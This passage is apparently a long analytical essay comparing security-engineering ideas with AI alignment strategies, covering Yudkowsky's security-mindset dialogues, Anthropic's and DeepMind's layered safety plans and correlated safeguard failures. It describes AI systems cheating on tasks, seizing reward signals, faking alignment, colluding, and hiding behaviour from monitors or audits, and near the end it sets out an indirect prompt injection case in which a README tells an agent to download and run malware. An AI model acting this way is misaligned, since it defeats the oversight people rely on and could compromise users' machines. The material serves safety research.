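A tool that deletes a security check improves its line count, so developers who use the count as a target reward the tool for removing code that a security engineer would want to keep. By line count, Blade and Chisel would look like the best tools.

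Bilal and colleagues studied only 11 programs, most of them small utilities, and their hand-made versions depend on their own judgment of what a task requires. But deleting files by mistake is a failure however one judges the task. Kurmus and colleagues largely avoided this danger by using options that Linux's developers already provided instead of editing the source code. Removing a whole feature through an option its developers maintain therefore seems much safer than removing whatever code a set of tests didn't run.

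### From flaws to attacks, and from scores to rankings

The number of flaws in a product is a poor guide to how likely attackers are to break into it. According to the security company VulnCheck (2026), organisations published more than 48,000 CVEs in 2025. By the end of the year, exploit code or details were available for 26 percent of those with 2025 identifiers, but attackers have so far used only 1 percent. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (;login:, 2018) gives an older estimate that attackers exploit about 15 percent of all disclosed vulnerabilities, and a smaller share of recent ones. Attacks are also concentrated on a few flaws. In one analysis of 20 previously unknown flaws, two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for only a few dozen.

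Attackers use so few flaws that luck can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one product has 100 flaws, another has 50, and each flaw has a 1 percent chance of being exploited. The product with 100 flaws will have more exploited flaws only about 47 percent of the time. The two will tie about 35 percent of the time, and the product with 50 flaws will have more exploited flaws the remaining 18 percent of the time.

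A flaw in a program with a hundred million users is worth more to a criminal than the same flaw in a program with a thousand, so a large program with few users may suffer fewer attacks than a small, popular one. Nayak, Marino and colleagues write in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others* (2014) that the number and severity of a product's vulnerabilities, together with its attack surface, "do not provide a full picture" of security in use. Attackers never exploit some vulnerabilities, partly because security technologies elsewhere in the system make them difficult to use.

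Fewer flaws could still matter if usable ones become scarce. Dumitraș (2014), who worked on the same study, cites what he calls anecdotal evidence of this scarcity. In 2013 the developer of Blackhole, a package of ready-made attacks for criminals, advertised a budget of $100,000 to buy attacks on flaws that were not yet public. If Dumitraș is right about the scarcity, removing flaws raises attackers' costs even when most of those flaws would never have led to a break-in.

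Different measures can also rank the same products differently. Brown and Pande used both CHISEL and CARVE to remove the same features from chown, a program that changes who owns a file. CHISEL removed 65 percent of the gadgets and CARVE only 26 percent. CHISEL's version was clearly better against attacks that chain gadgets through return instructions. CARVE's version had gadgets for 5 of the 11 kinds of operation needed for a practical attack of this type, up from 3 in the original. But CARVE's version was safer against attacks that use jump or call instructions, because it had fewer usable gadgets and they were harder to use.

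Rankings by size are more reliable when the systems are closely related and their counts differ widely. Kurmus and colleagues compared a kernel they had tailored for a web server with an ordinary kernel whose loadable modules were perfectly isolated, so that an attacker gained nothing by taking one over. A confined attacker could reach 425,361 lines of the tailored kernel and 2,064,526 lines of the other. The counts of functions with a past CVE were 203 and 390, respectively. The line count therefore ranked the two kernels in the same order as the CVE count, but it showed an almost fivefold difference where the CVE count showed about a twofold one.

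For unrelated products, the evidence is little more than Manadhata and Wing's comparison of two FTP servers. For a convincing test, researchers would have to score many pairs of products that do the same job for similar numbers of users, then record attacks on them for several years. None of these studies did that. A sevenfold reduction in reachable lines is a good reason to prefer one configuration of Linux to another that does the same work, but a difference of less than a tenth, like the one between the two FTP servers, is too small to justify choosing one product over another.

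## The case for preferring alignment methods that assume less

Engineers can check their preference for small trusted bases against decades of vulnerability records. Yudkowsky's similar preference for alignment methods that assume less rests mainly on an argument from computer security. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. He made the argument in two fictional dialogues that MIRI published in 2017, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

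In both, a security professional called Coral, who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky, explains her field to a philanthropist called Amber. Coral thinks many programmers have "ordinary paranoia", meaning they imagine possible attacks and block each one. Fewer have the deeper skill of guarding against mistakes in their own reasoning about why the system is safe. Part of that skill is basing the reasoning on "as few assumptions as possible".

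### Four ways to protect a password file

A computer needs something to compare with the password a user types. The simplest choice is a file that lists every password, but anyone who reads the file can log in as any user.

A programmer with ordinary paranoia might hide the file in a special part of the disk. Coral objects that the code protecting that part may well have bugs, because it runs less often than most code, and that an attacker may find a way to bypass it and read the disk.

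Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must also be on the computer, where an attacker could steal it. Amber answers that the attacker would then have to steal two things. In that case, Coral asks, why not encrypt the key as well, and go on until there are seven keys in different places?

Seven keys are hardly better than two because one failure can expose them all. An attacker who has read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other keys are on the same disk. If each of the eight hiding places had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance of losing all eight would be 1 in 100 million. But if there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a bug that exposes the whole disk, the chance of losing all eight is at least 1 in 100. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which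 may introduce such a bug.

Coral's solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. When someone types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. Typing a stolen hash at the login prompt doesn't work, because the computer hashes it again.

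| What the computer stores | What the safety argument needs | What an attacker gets by reading the whole disk |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in a hidden file | Nobody can read the file | Every password |
| Encrypted passwords and a hidden key | Nobody can read both the file and the key | Every password |
| Encrypted passwords and seven hidden keys | Nobody can read the file and all seven keys | Every password |
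| One-way hashes | Nobody can get from a hash to the password | Hashes |

Hiding or encrypting passwords makes them harder to steal, but the computer can still recover them, so an attacker might get it to do so. With hashing, the safety argument no longer depends on assuming that nobody can read the disk.

Hashing adds an assumption of its own, that nobody can reverse the hash. Every row of the table has one entry in the middle column, so the four designs would tie on a simple count. Hashing is better because cryptographers have spent years trying to break the standard hash functions, while perhaps nobody outside the project has examined the code that hides the file.

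Coral would still stop attackers from reading the disk, in case someone has secretly broken the hash. She would also add a salt, a random value that the computer mixes into each password before hashing it. The salt gives users with weak passwords some protection, because an attacker has to work on each account separately.

### Why rare failures matter

Coral uses a calculation to explain why an assumption that almost always holds may not be good enough. A system that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, or more than 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, the chance that a random input is bad is about 1 in 10²³⁰⁰. At a billion random inputs per second, the first failure should take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But someone who understands the system and is looking for a bad input may find one quickly.

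When Amber concludes that the problem is a clever adversary, Coral answers that the adversary's search matters more than its hostility. Any process that selects strongly for a particular outcome can push a system into states its designers never considered. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the lesson carries over to AI, since an advanced system may be a capable optimizer that searches effectively for outcomes its designers did not foresee, even if nobody intends any harm.

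*AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of an AI built to improve the compression of its sensory data. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that such an AI would do science and create art. Both might improve compression somewhat, but the AI could do far better by setting up a source that sends it encrypted strings of zeros and later reveals the key. The strings look random until the key arrives, and then they can be compressed to almost nothing.

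Anyone who expects a goal to produce a certain result assumes that every other possible result scores lower on that goal. "An AI that maximizes compression will do science" is a single assumption, but it covers an enormous number of alternatives, and the AI will test as many of them as it can find. Arbital describes a similar problem with AIXI, a theoretical AI design that maximizes a reward signal. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that its creators would control the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal.

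In the sequel, Coral concludes that everything an attacker can reach is a liability, along with everything those parts interact with, and so on: "You have to build all of it robustly!" She compares Ubuntu with OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. She claims that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does, because its attack surface would be too large, its developers couldn't review that much code with the care they take, and they "can't hold that many assumptions in their minds". Coral is applying Anderson's reason for a small reference monitor to assumptions.

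Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He considers raising children an important analogue of training AI, and parents don't do it with a security mindset. A system in training is also less exposed to adversaries than ordinary computer systems are, although it may meet hostile users later.

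Yudkowsky would answer that selection is enough, since training on human ratings can favour answers that fool the raters even though nobody intended it. Pope's objection is stronger as a point about degree. A weak search will leave most rare failures undiscovered, so an assumption that holds in nearly every case may be good enough. An assumption is therefore more dangerous the harder something searches for cases where it fails.

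### A design that works at any speed

Yudkowsky's main AI example in MIRI's first dialogue comes from a conversation about an AI system that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching. He wanted to measure the rate of improvement inside the system. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed, because the code should do no harm at any speed.

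An operator with a suspend button can stop an AI system in time only if they are paying attention and the danger develops more slowly than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount, until a programmer has checked the changes. If the system works as intended, it stops in time even if the improvement takes a millisecond. For the same reason, he would let an AI use a newly discovered capability only after an operator has approved it, instead of relying on the operator to forbid dangerous ones quickly enough.

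This is a clearer example than the password file. Both designs need a reliable sign that the system has changed, a working way to suspend it, and a person who can judge whether the changes are safe. If these are equally reliable in both, the automatic design makes nearly the same assumptions as the manual one, except that it doesn't need the operator to be attentive and fast. Its assumptions are nearly a subset of the manual design's, so it is better under almost any weighting of them.

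The shared assumptions could still be false. For example, a system that improves itself might find a way to improve without changing the measurement. Yudkowsky accepts that the design could fail because of some other mistake, but thinks this is better than having a system that does harm even when it works as intended.

He applies the same reasoning to an AI's aims. If an AI would hurt people once it had unlimited power, only its lack of power keeps them safe. Developers could try to block every harmful plan the AI might find, but they would be assuming that they had thought of them all. Yudkowsky would rather they built a system that never searches for such plans. He doesn't explain in the dialogue how to build one, and building one is much harder than adding an automatic pause.

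### When more assumptions or more defences are better

Yudkowsky's character Coral says that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so "simplicity isn't everything". A developer who removes a well-tested assumption by relying on a doubtful one makes the argument worse.

He also accepts fallback defences, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to work with. There should also be a main defence that is supposed to work without them. Coral describes an amateur who encrypts a message with twenty home-made codes in sequence, thinking that they can't all be breakable. She says an intern at the US National Security Agency would crack the result in an afternoon.

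Arbital describes a historical case in which an extra mechanism made a cipher less secure. The German Enigma machine scrambled each letter by passing it through three rotating wheels. In 1926 its designers added a reflector that sent the letter back through the wheels, so each wheel scrambled it twice. But the reflector also meant that no letter could come out as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain word could then rule out every position where a letter of the word lined up with the same letter in the coded text.

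The password design meets both conditions. Hashing is the main defence, and protecting the disk helps if hashing fails. Users do not need to read the file of hashes, so denying them access has little downside.

Coral doesn't demand this much care for every product. If a program isn't connected to the internet, handles no money or valuable data and can't injure anyone, she thinks its developers can reasonably fix bugs as they appear. For a new kind of system that must resist attack, she estimates, without giving data, that security adds at least two years or 50 percent to development time, whichever is less. One reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, argued that even banks may be right to tolerate some fraud, because the losses are small compared with their other costs and they can reimburse customers. This is a good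 defence of many ordinary products, but it doesn't apply to an AI failure that nobody could reverse or pay for.

### Plans built on convenient assumptions

Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. When Coral tells her that the project has almost no chance of being secure, Amber proposes to carry on as if Coral were wrong, since she can succeed only if Coral is wrong. Coral replies that someone might do this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely condition, but that people who do it repeatedly soon end up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being true, there is only a 1 in 125 chance that all three are true.

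Several years later, a MIRI staff member made a similar argument about alignment research in an online discussion. Speaking for MIRI's view as they understood it, they warned against the habit of assuming difficulties away, and wrote that research is doomed once it freely makes several such assumptions. They preferred projects that will probably fail but would help in the circumstances we are likely to face, over projects that are more likely to succeed but wouldn't help in those circumstances. They thought almost the whole field was doing the second kind of work.

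This argument counts against improbable assumptions, so it need not rule out a plan with five nearly certain ones. It also sets a standard that MIRI had trouble meeting. The same staff member reported that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. A strict standard can be right even if nobody can meet it yet, but it does little to help a developer choose between methods that all fall short.

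### Whether everything must be robust

One reader of the sequel on the discussion site LessWrong thought Coral was wrong that everything an attacker can reach, directly or indirectly, must be robust. The reader wrote that Coral didn't seem to know about trusted computing bases, and that Qubes was, in a sense, doing what she said was impossible. Qubes runs programs in separate virtual machines, so its developers need, as a first approximation, a correct hypervisor instead of a correct operating system.

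The reader thought alignment researchers should also look for ways to reframe their problem to make it easier. The reader also worried that a non-profit such as MIRI has a financial interest in making the problem seem as hard as possible.

Someone who had discussed the dialogue with Yudkowsky before its publication replied that they didn't know much about Qubes. But they thought it sounded like ordinary MIRI practice to divide up a problem, separate the trusted parts from the untrusted ones, and rely as little as possible on the less trusted parts. They gave the example of corrigibility, Yudkowsky's term for an AI system's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. The developers of a corrigible system don't have to assume that they gave it the right goals on the first try. According to the reply, Yudkowsky had said that if alignment turns out to be surprisingly easy, one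 of the most likely reasons is that a good enough form of corrigibility is easy to train.

Another commenter, who admired Qubes, thought it partly supported Coral because its developers had put security first from the start, accepting limits on the user interface and graphics performance. The commenter also called Qubes a mitigation, since attackers sometimes escape from Xen and can use timing to infer secrets across virtual machines. The first reader agreed that secure software needs security as a goal from the beginning.

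Coral's statement is too strong if taken literally, because the banking files on a Qubes computer can be safe even if the web browser isn't robust. The hypervisor still has to be robust, as she demands.

Alignment researchers who want to copy Qubes need an equivalent of its hypervisor. A Qubes user can do banking without taking anything from the virtual machine used for browsing, so strict separation causes little inconvenience. But people build AI systems to use their output, so some of it has to leave the compartment and influence what people do. Even a perfect barrier around the AI would not make that output safe to act on.

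### Writing the assumptions down

To decide what must be robust, developers need to know what their safety argument assumes. Coral suggests an exercise, though she isn't sure it will help: write the argument down, check that it includes every factual assumption, then ask whether you really believe each one. Amber begins with an assumption that the login system keeps out attackers. Coral rejects this because it only restates what Amber hopes will happen. She wants neutral statements of fact, and they work towards them in stages:

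1. Nobody can guess the password of any user with dangerous privileges.
2. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.
3. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, no attacker keeps trying for as long as a month, and no attacker opens as many as 300,000 connections at once.

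One guess per second on each of 300,000 connections for a month comes to about 800 billion guesses, which is under a trillion. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 quadrillion, so a trillion guesses have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of success.

Writing the assumptions in this form also shows where they stop applying. The limits on guessing work only at the login prompt. An attacker who steals the file of hashes and can test a billion guesses per second on another computer can try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about 13 days, so Coral has good reason to protect the disk even after hashing the passwords.

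The exercise has turned one assumption into four, just as seL4's developers lengthened their list by describing its entries in more detail. Yudkowsky recommends resting a safety argument on few assumptions, but neither dialogue gives a rule for counting them, and scoring arguments by their number of sentences would penalize people for following his advice. A 2017 summary of MIRI's strategy instead requires developers to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their explanation of why a system is aligned.

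Yudkowsky also tries the exercise on AI. He wants to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" (AGI means an AI with general, human-like abilities) with statements about which systems a training process can produce and what properties they all share. He concedes that his own attempt still includes too much about what he wants to happen.

A list of assumptions may also be short only because nobody has written them all down. In a LessWrong discussion of how to reduce the risk from false assumptions, one commenter described a dispute among biologists who use DNA to work out how species are related. A method called maximum parsimony picks the family tree that requires the fewest genetic changes. Joseph Felsenstein introduced an alternative, maximum likelihood, based on an explicit statistical model of how DNA changes. Critics objected that his method made assumptions and parsimony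 did not. Felsenstein answered with a family tree of four species for which parsimony becomes more certain to give the wrong result as the amount of data grows.

Parsimony had also worked only under certain conditions, which its users had not stated. Conversely, a method may keep working when some of its stated assumptions are false. Biologists in this field now rely heavily on simulation, generating data under known conditions to see which methods recover the correct tree.

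## The case for several imperfect safeguards instead

Developers who can't find a safety argument with few assumptions, or can't be sure their list is complete, can instead use several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This usually lengthens the list of assumptions, but each one matters less. Suppose three assumptions each have an independent 10 percent chance of being false. A safety argument that needs all three has a 27 percent chance of failing. If each assumption instead supports a separate safeguard, and any one safeguard is enough to prevent harm, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1 percent, even though the number of assumptions is the same.

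Two leading AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published plans in 2025 that rely on this kind of redundancy.

### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters. The plan is for early AGI systems, about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would try to train such a system to be aligned, accept that they might fail, and concentrate on noticing and correcting the failure. The process has seven steps:

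1. Start with a model that has already learned from a large body of data.
2. Train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest, using existing methods such as human ratings.
3. Audit it several times along the way, using many methods at once.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, look quickly for the likely cause.
5. Return to an earlier point in the training, change whatever seems to have gone wrong, and try again.
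6. Repeat until the audits find nothing. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans and explain why alignment seems so hard.
7. Release the system gradually and keep monitoring it. If serious warning signs appear, go back to step 4.

The auditors would examine the model's internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour, and prompt it outside the usual format of a user talking to an assistant. Anthropic had already tried a small version of this. It tested partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7, found signs of cheating on programming tasks, and partly corrected the problem by changing the training.

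The plan depends on two hypotheses: that the process will end after reasonably few rounds, and that a model which then shows no warning signs is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic accepts a plan with so many parts because it doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt will work. Gaining that understanding could take many years, and competition makes it unlikely that all companies will wait. Developers who follow the plan largely give up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety".

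Yudkowsky accepts fallback defences behind a main defence that is meant to work alone, but the bumpers plan has no such main defence. Anthropic doesn't expect any single detection method to be reliable enough, but thinks that about half a dozen good ones would together catch any dangerous misalignment in a system at this level. To escape them all, the system would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its internal activity or written reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities from artificial tests while people regularly checked its work.

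Anthropic cites a trial as evidence that detection is feasible. In it, several independent methods revealed facts about a model that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that it knew of essentially no cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. However, the trial took place under fairly favourable conditions, and the known cases exclude any misalignment that everyone missed.

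Repeating the process can also weaken the tests. When developers retrain a model that failed an audit, they select for models that pass, and a model can pass either because it is aligned or because the audit missed its misalignment. Suppose aligned models always pass, a misaligned one has a 1 percent chance of passing, and attempts are independent. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, the first model to pass has about a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. If 99 percent do, the chance is about 50 percent. Only about one model in 50 would pass in that case, so a long series of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

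Anthropic thinks developers with excellent versions of all its proposed bumpers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm to the tests. With only two or three bumpers and some bad luck, a few rounds could do too much harm. Anthropic expects the plan to start failing for systems that reason far better than people, because existing training may no longer align them and they may get past the audits in ways no human tester could have foreseen. It hopes earlier, safer systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

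### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind also chose methods that developers can use soon. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while more improvised ones will be ready sooner, "but with rough edges". They recommend theoretical work and formal methods as longer-term research, so they disagree with Yudkowsky partly over how much can wait for that research.

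They state five assumptions about how AI will develop, and what follows from each for safety:

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building leading systems by applying learning and search to ever more computing power and data | Safety methods should fit this way of building AI |
| AI capabilities won't stop at human level | Human overseers will need help from AI |
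| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Developers need methods they can put in place quickly |
| AI that automates research could accelerate its own development | AI may have to do safety work too, to keep pace |
| Capabilities won't jump far ahead without a comparable jump in computing power or research effort | Developers can test their methods as systems improve and find false assumptions in time |

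The first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. People may not be able to judge the work of a more capable system, so developers would use AI to help them. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Developers would also look for situations where the model is likely to behave badly and include them in its training.

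The second line of defense is meant to prevent severe harm if the model turns out to be misaligned anyway. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. A monitor that uses little compute would check everything the model does and pass suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that uses more.

These two lines of defence could fail together because the expensive monitor may use the same AI-assisted oversight as the training. A model that can mislead that oversight could both learn bad behaviour in training and hide it from the monitor later. A monitor that is itself an AI system may also be misaligned and deliberately fail to report what it detects. Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare for this possibility.

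The lines of defense also protect different things. If training fails but monitoring works, people are safe from severe harm, but they can't count on the model to try its best to align its successor. Shah and colleagues expect developers to need that help eventually.

Both lines depend on the last assumption in the table, that capabilities won't suddenly jump. If they did, developers would have tested the training methods and monitors only on much weaker systems. Shah and colleagues cite a study of past technologies that found sudden leaps were uncommon. They also cite research that found broad measures of AI performance were predictable to within about 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold. Performance on particular tasks has occasionally jumped much further, and they don't rule out a larger discontinuity.

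Other assumptions would be less dangerous if they proved false. If progress under the current approach stalled, many of the plan's methods would become less relevant, but so would the danger they address. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink the plan if a different way of building AI replaced the current one.

By stating these assumptions, they let critics test them. Their plan includes stress tests in which a separate team tries to show that an assumption is false. Testing the assumptions is more useful than counting them, because the team can concentrate on any assumption that, if false, would defeat both lines of defence.

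### When safeguards fail together

The effect of a shared weakness is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a probability *c* that something defeats every layer of defence at once. Otherwise, each of *k* layers fails independently with probability *q*. The probability that they all fail is:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ᵏ

With *c* = 0.05, *q* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1 percent. The shared cause accounts for 98 percent of the total.

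A single layer fails 14.5 percent of the time in this example. The table shows how the overall failure rate changes as developers add layers, and what it would be if layers with the same individual failure rate were fully independent.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, with a shared cause | Chance that all fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
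| 6 | 5.0001% | 0.0009% |

The second layer is very useful, but the last three together reduce the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With three layers, halving *q* would lower the total only from 5.10 to 5.01 percent, while halving *c* would lower it to 2.6 percent. A single safeguard with a 4 percent chance of failing would be better than any number of these layers. This is the strongest argument for preferring one well-understood method to many doubtful ones, though it helps only if such a method exists.

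Yudkowsky's password file with seven hidden keys has the same problem, since one bug that exposes the disk exposes every key. Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem in machinery for decades. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions one of their measures, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In the example above, the beta factor is 0.05 / 0.145, or about 34 percent.

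Software engineers once hoped to avoid common failures by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this and found that the versions did not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repetition of their experiment with AI, in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used five coding agents and 23 models to produce 48 versions of the original program in three languages. Many failures again coincided. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. If so, *c* could rise as systems improve, which would be a problem for any plan that uses AI to monitor AI.

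Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a second layer helps if it blocks anything the first lets through, even when the two layers' failures are correlated. They found correlated failures among seven safeguards for language models, but much of the correlation could be because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Where they could measure a difference, the combined safeguards let through more than they had estimated from testing each one separately. Extra layers can also make a model much less useful to ordinary users. In one comparison, the combination refused 83 percent of harmless requests, against an estimate of 60 percent.

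Developers therefore need to test safeguards together. Anthropic proposes that researchers who know all the bumpers build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the whole set. If one audit usually catches the models that another misses, this would support redundancy. If the same few models get past nearly every audit, adding more audits of those kinds won't help much. Failing to get any model through is encouraging but weaker evidence, because the researchers can try only a small fraction of the possible misaligned models.

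### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked to what extent alignment techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions.

They considered seven techniques:

- **Human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback (RLAIF)** replaces or supplements those ratings with the judgments of another AI that applies written rules.
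- **Weak-to-strong generalization** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
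- **Iterated amplification** has a person break a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system to do what the person and those systems can do together.

For each technique, Dung and Mai judged whether seven conditions would create a real chance of failure. In the table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
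|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
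| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over in dangerous ways | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization need few extra resources and fit easily into current training, but they have five weaknesses in common. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, which is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. All the techniques except Scientist AI have that weakness, so it is a good candidate for the shared cause *c*.

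Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when other techniques do. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails in 10 percent of cases. Adding one that fails in only 5 percent, all of which also defeat the existing safeguard, leaves a 5 percent risk that both fail. Adding one that fails independently in 20 percent of cases leaves a 2 percent risk. Ranking each method by its own assumption count would not show that the less reliable addition is better.

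Scientist AI has the fewest definite weaknesses, but one is that it would probably be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to pay for it. Combining Scientist AI with other techniques would also require a lot of research, as would adding debate to current training.

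The table records the judgments of Dung and Mai, who call their analysis exploratory. Their text sometimes contradicts it, for example by describing deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification. Two techniques that share a "yes" will not necessarily fail at the same time, and techniques with different weaknesses can fail together if several bad conditions arise at once. The table also doesn't assess the monitoring and audits in the two companies' plans. Dung and Mai deliberately left such measures out, though they consider them promising additions because these measures work so differently from training.

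### Whether training has an adversary

Red teams, monitors and layered defences all come from fields where people expect attacks or accidents. Quintin Pope, who rejects the comparison between machine learning and computer security, argues that a security measure which blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He considers an alignment method that produces a well-aligned system 99 percent of the time close to a full solution, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, doesn't adapt to exploit the remaining 1 percent.

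Pope gives other reasons to doubt intuitions from security. Adding the salt to a password after hashing it, instead of before, makes the salt nearly useless, but a model often still works after researchers double its size or swap two neighbouring layers. Security experts also usually know when they have broken something, while alignment researchers often disagree about whether an experiment has revealed a serious flaw, which makes it harder to learn by breaking things. This is also a problem for DeepMind's stress tests, because a team can refute an assumption only if people agree on what would count as a refutation.

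Pope also denies that a good system must resist every possible attack. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but people with good values try to avoid such situations. He argues that an AI system that wants to keep its values could similarly take steps to protect itself from manipulation. He thinks training a system to do this is much easier than making it immune to all hostile inputs.

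For the remaining 1 percent, Pope suggests training several systems and having them check one another, so he relies on redundancy too. If the systems failed independently, the chance that three were all misaligned would be 1 in a million. But the same method would produce all three. If half of the 1 percent risk comes from a shared cause, the chance that all three are misaligned is about 0.5 percent, and adding more systems barely reduces it.

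The main reply to Pope is that the adversary could be the trained system itself. Training selects for high scores, and a model that behaves well only when people are checking could score as highly as an aligned one. Pope agrees that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he thinks developers should aim not to create one, and that the work of avoiding it isn't adversarial. He doubts that training is likely to produce a hidden planner that manipulates its own training, partly because he thinks the arguments for this rely on poor analogies with evolution.

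Since Pope wrote in 2023, researchers have found more evidence for the reply. Anthropic cites several studies suggesting that some ways of using standard training methods can produce models that try to subvert human control. Dung and Mai say there is recent, tentative evidence that models may pretend to be aligned. These results make it hard to claim that the trained system will never be an adversary, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces one.

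Security methods would still have a role even if misalignment were rare. Suppose Pope is right that 99 percent of training runs produce an aligned system. Monitoring matters most in the other 1 percent, where the system may be trying to evade it. Developers therefore need to know how often a monitor catches a misaligned model that is trying to hide, and the monitor's success rate on ordinary mistakes could be a poor guide to this. Pope's argument is more persuasive about choosing a training method than about testing the safeguards around the trained system.

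Pope's view would gain support if, as models became more capable, their bad behaviour continued to look like ordinary error and was equally common whether or not they could tell that someone was watching. Models behaving worse when they believed nobody was checking would support his critics. So would evidence that training models not to trigger a monitor taught them to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Because of this last possibility, Shah and colleagues warn that developers may want to keep the monitor's judgments out of the training.

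## Where a language model stands in the trusted base of an AI agent

Google DeepMind's second line of defence treats the model as an untrusted insider. Since 2025, several groups of security researchers have examined the same idea using concepts from operating-system security. They study agents, in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and using the results to decide what to do next. They disagree about whether the model belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), partly because they define the TCB differently.

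*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of agent security, gives an example that helps to compare the definitions. A programmer asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set up a copy on her computer. The assistant, which can browse the web and run commands, picks a project and reads its README, the file that explains how to install it. An attacker has added a line to this file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a malicious program. If the model obeys, the attacker gets into the machine without finding a flaw in any ordinary software. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Suppose the computer also holds a file of secret keys to the programmer's cloud account.

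### The model inside the base

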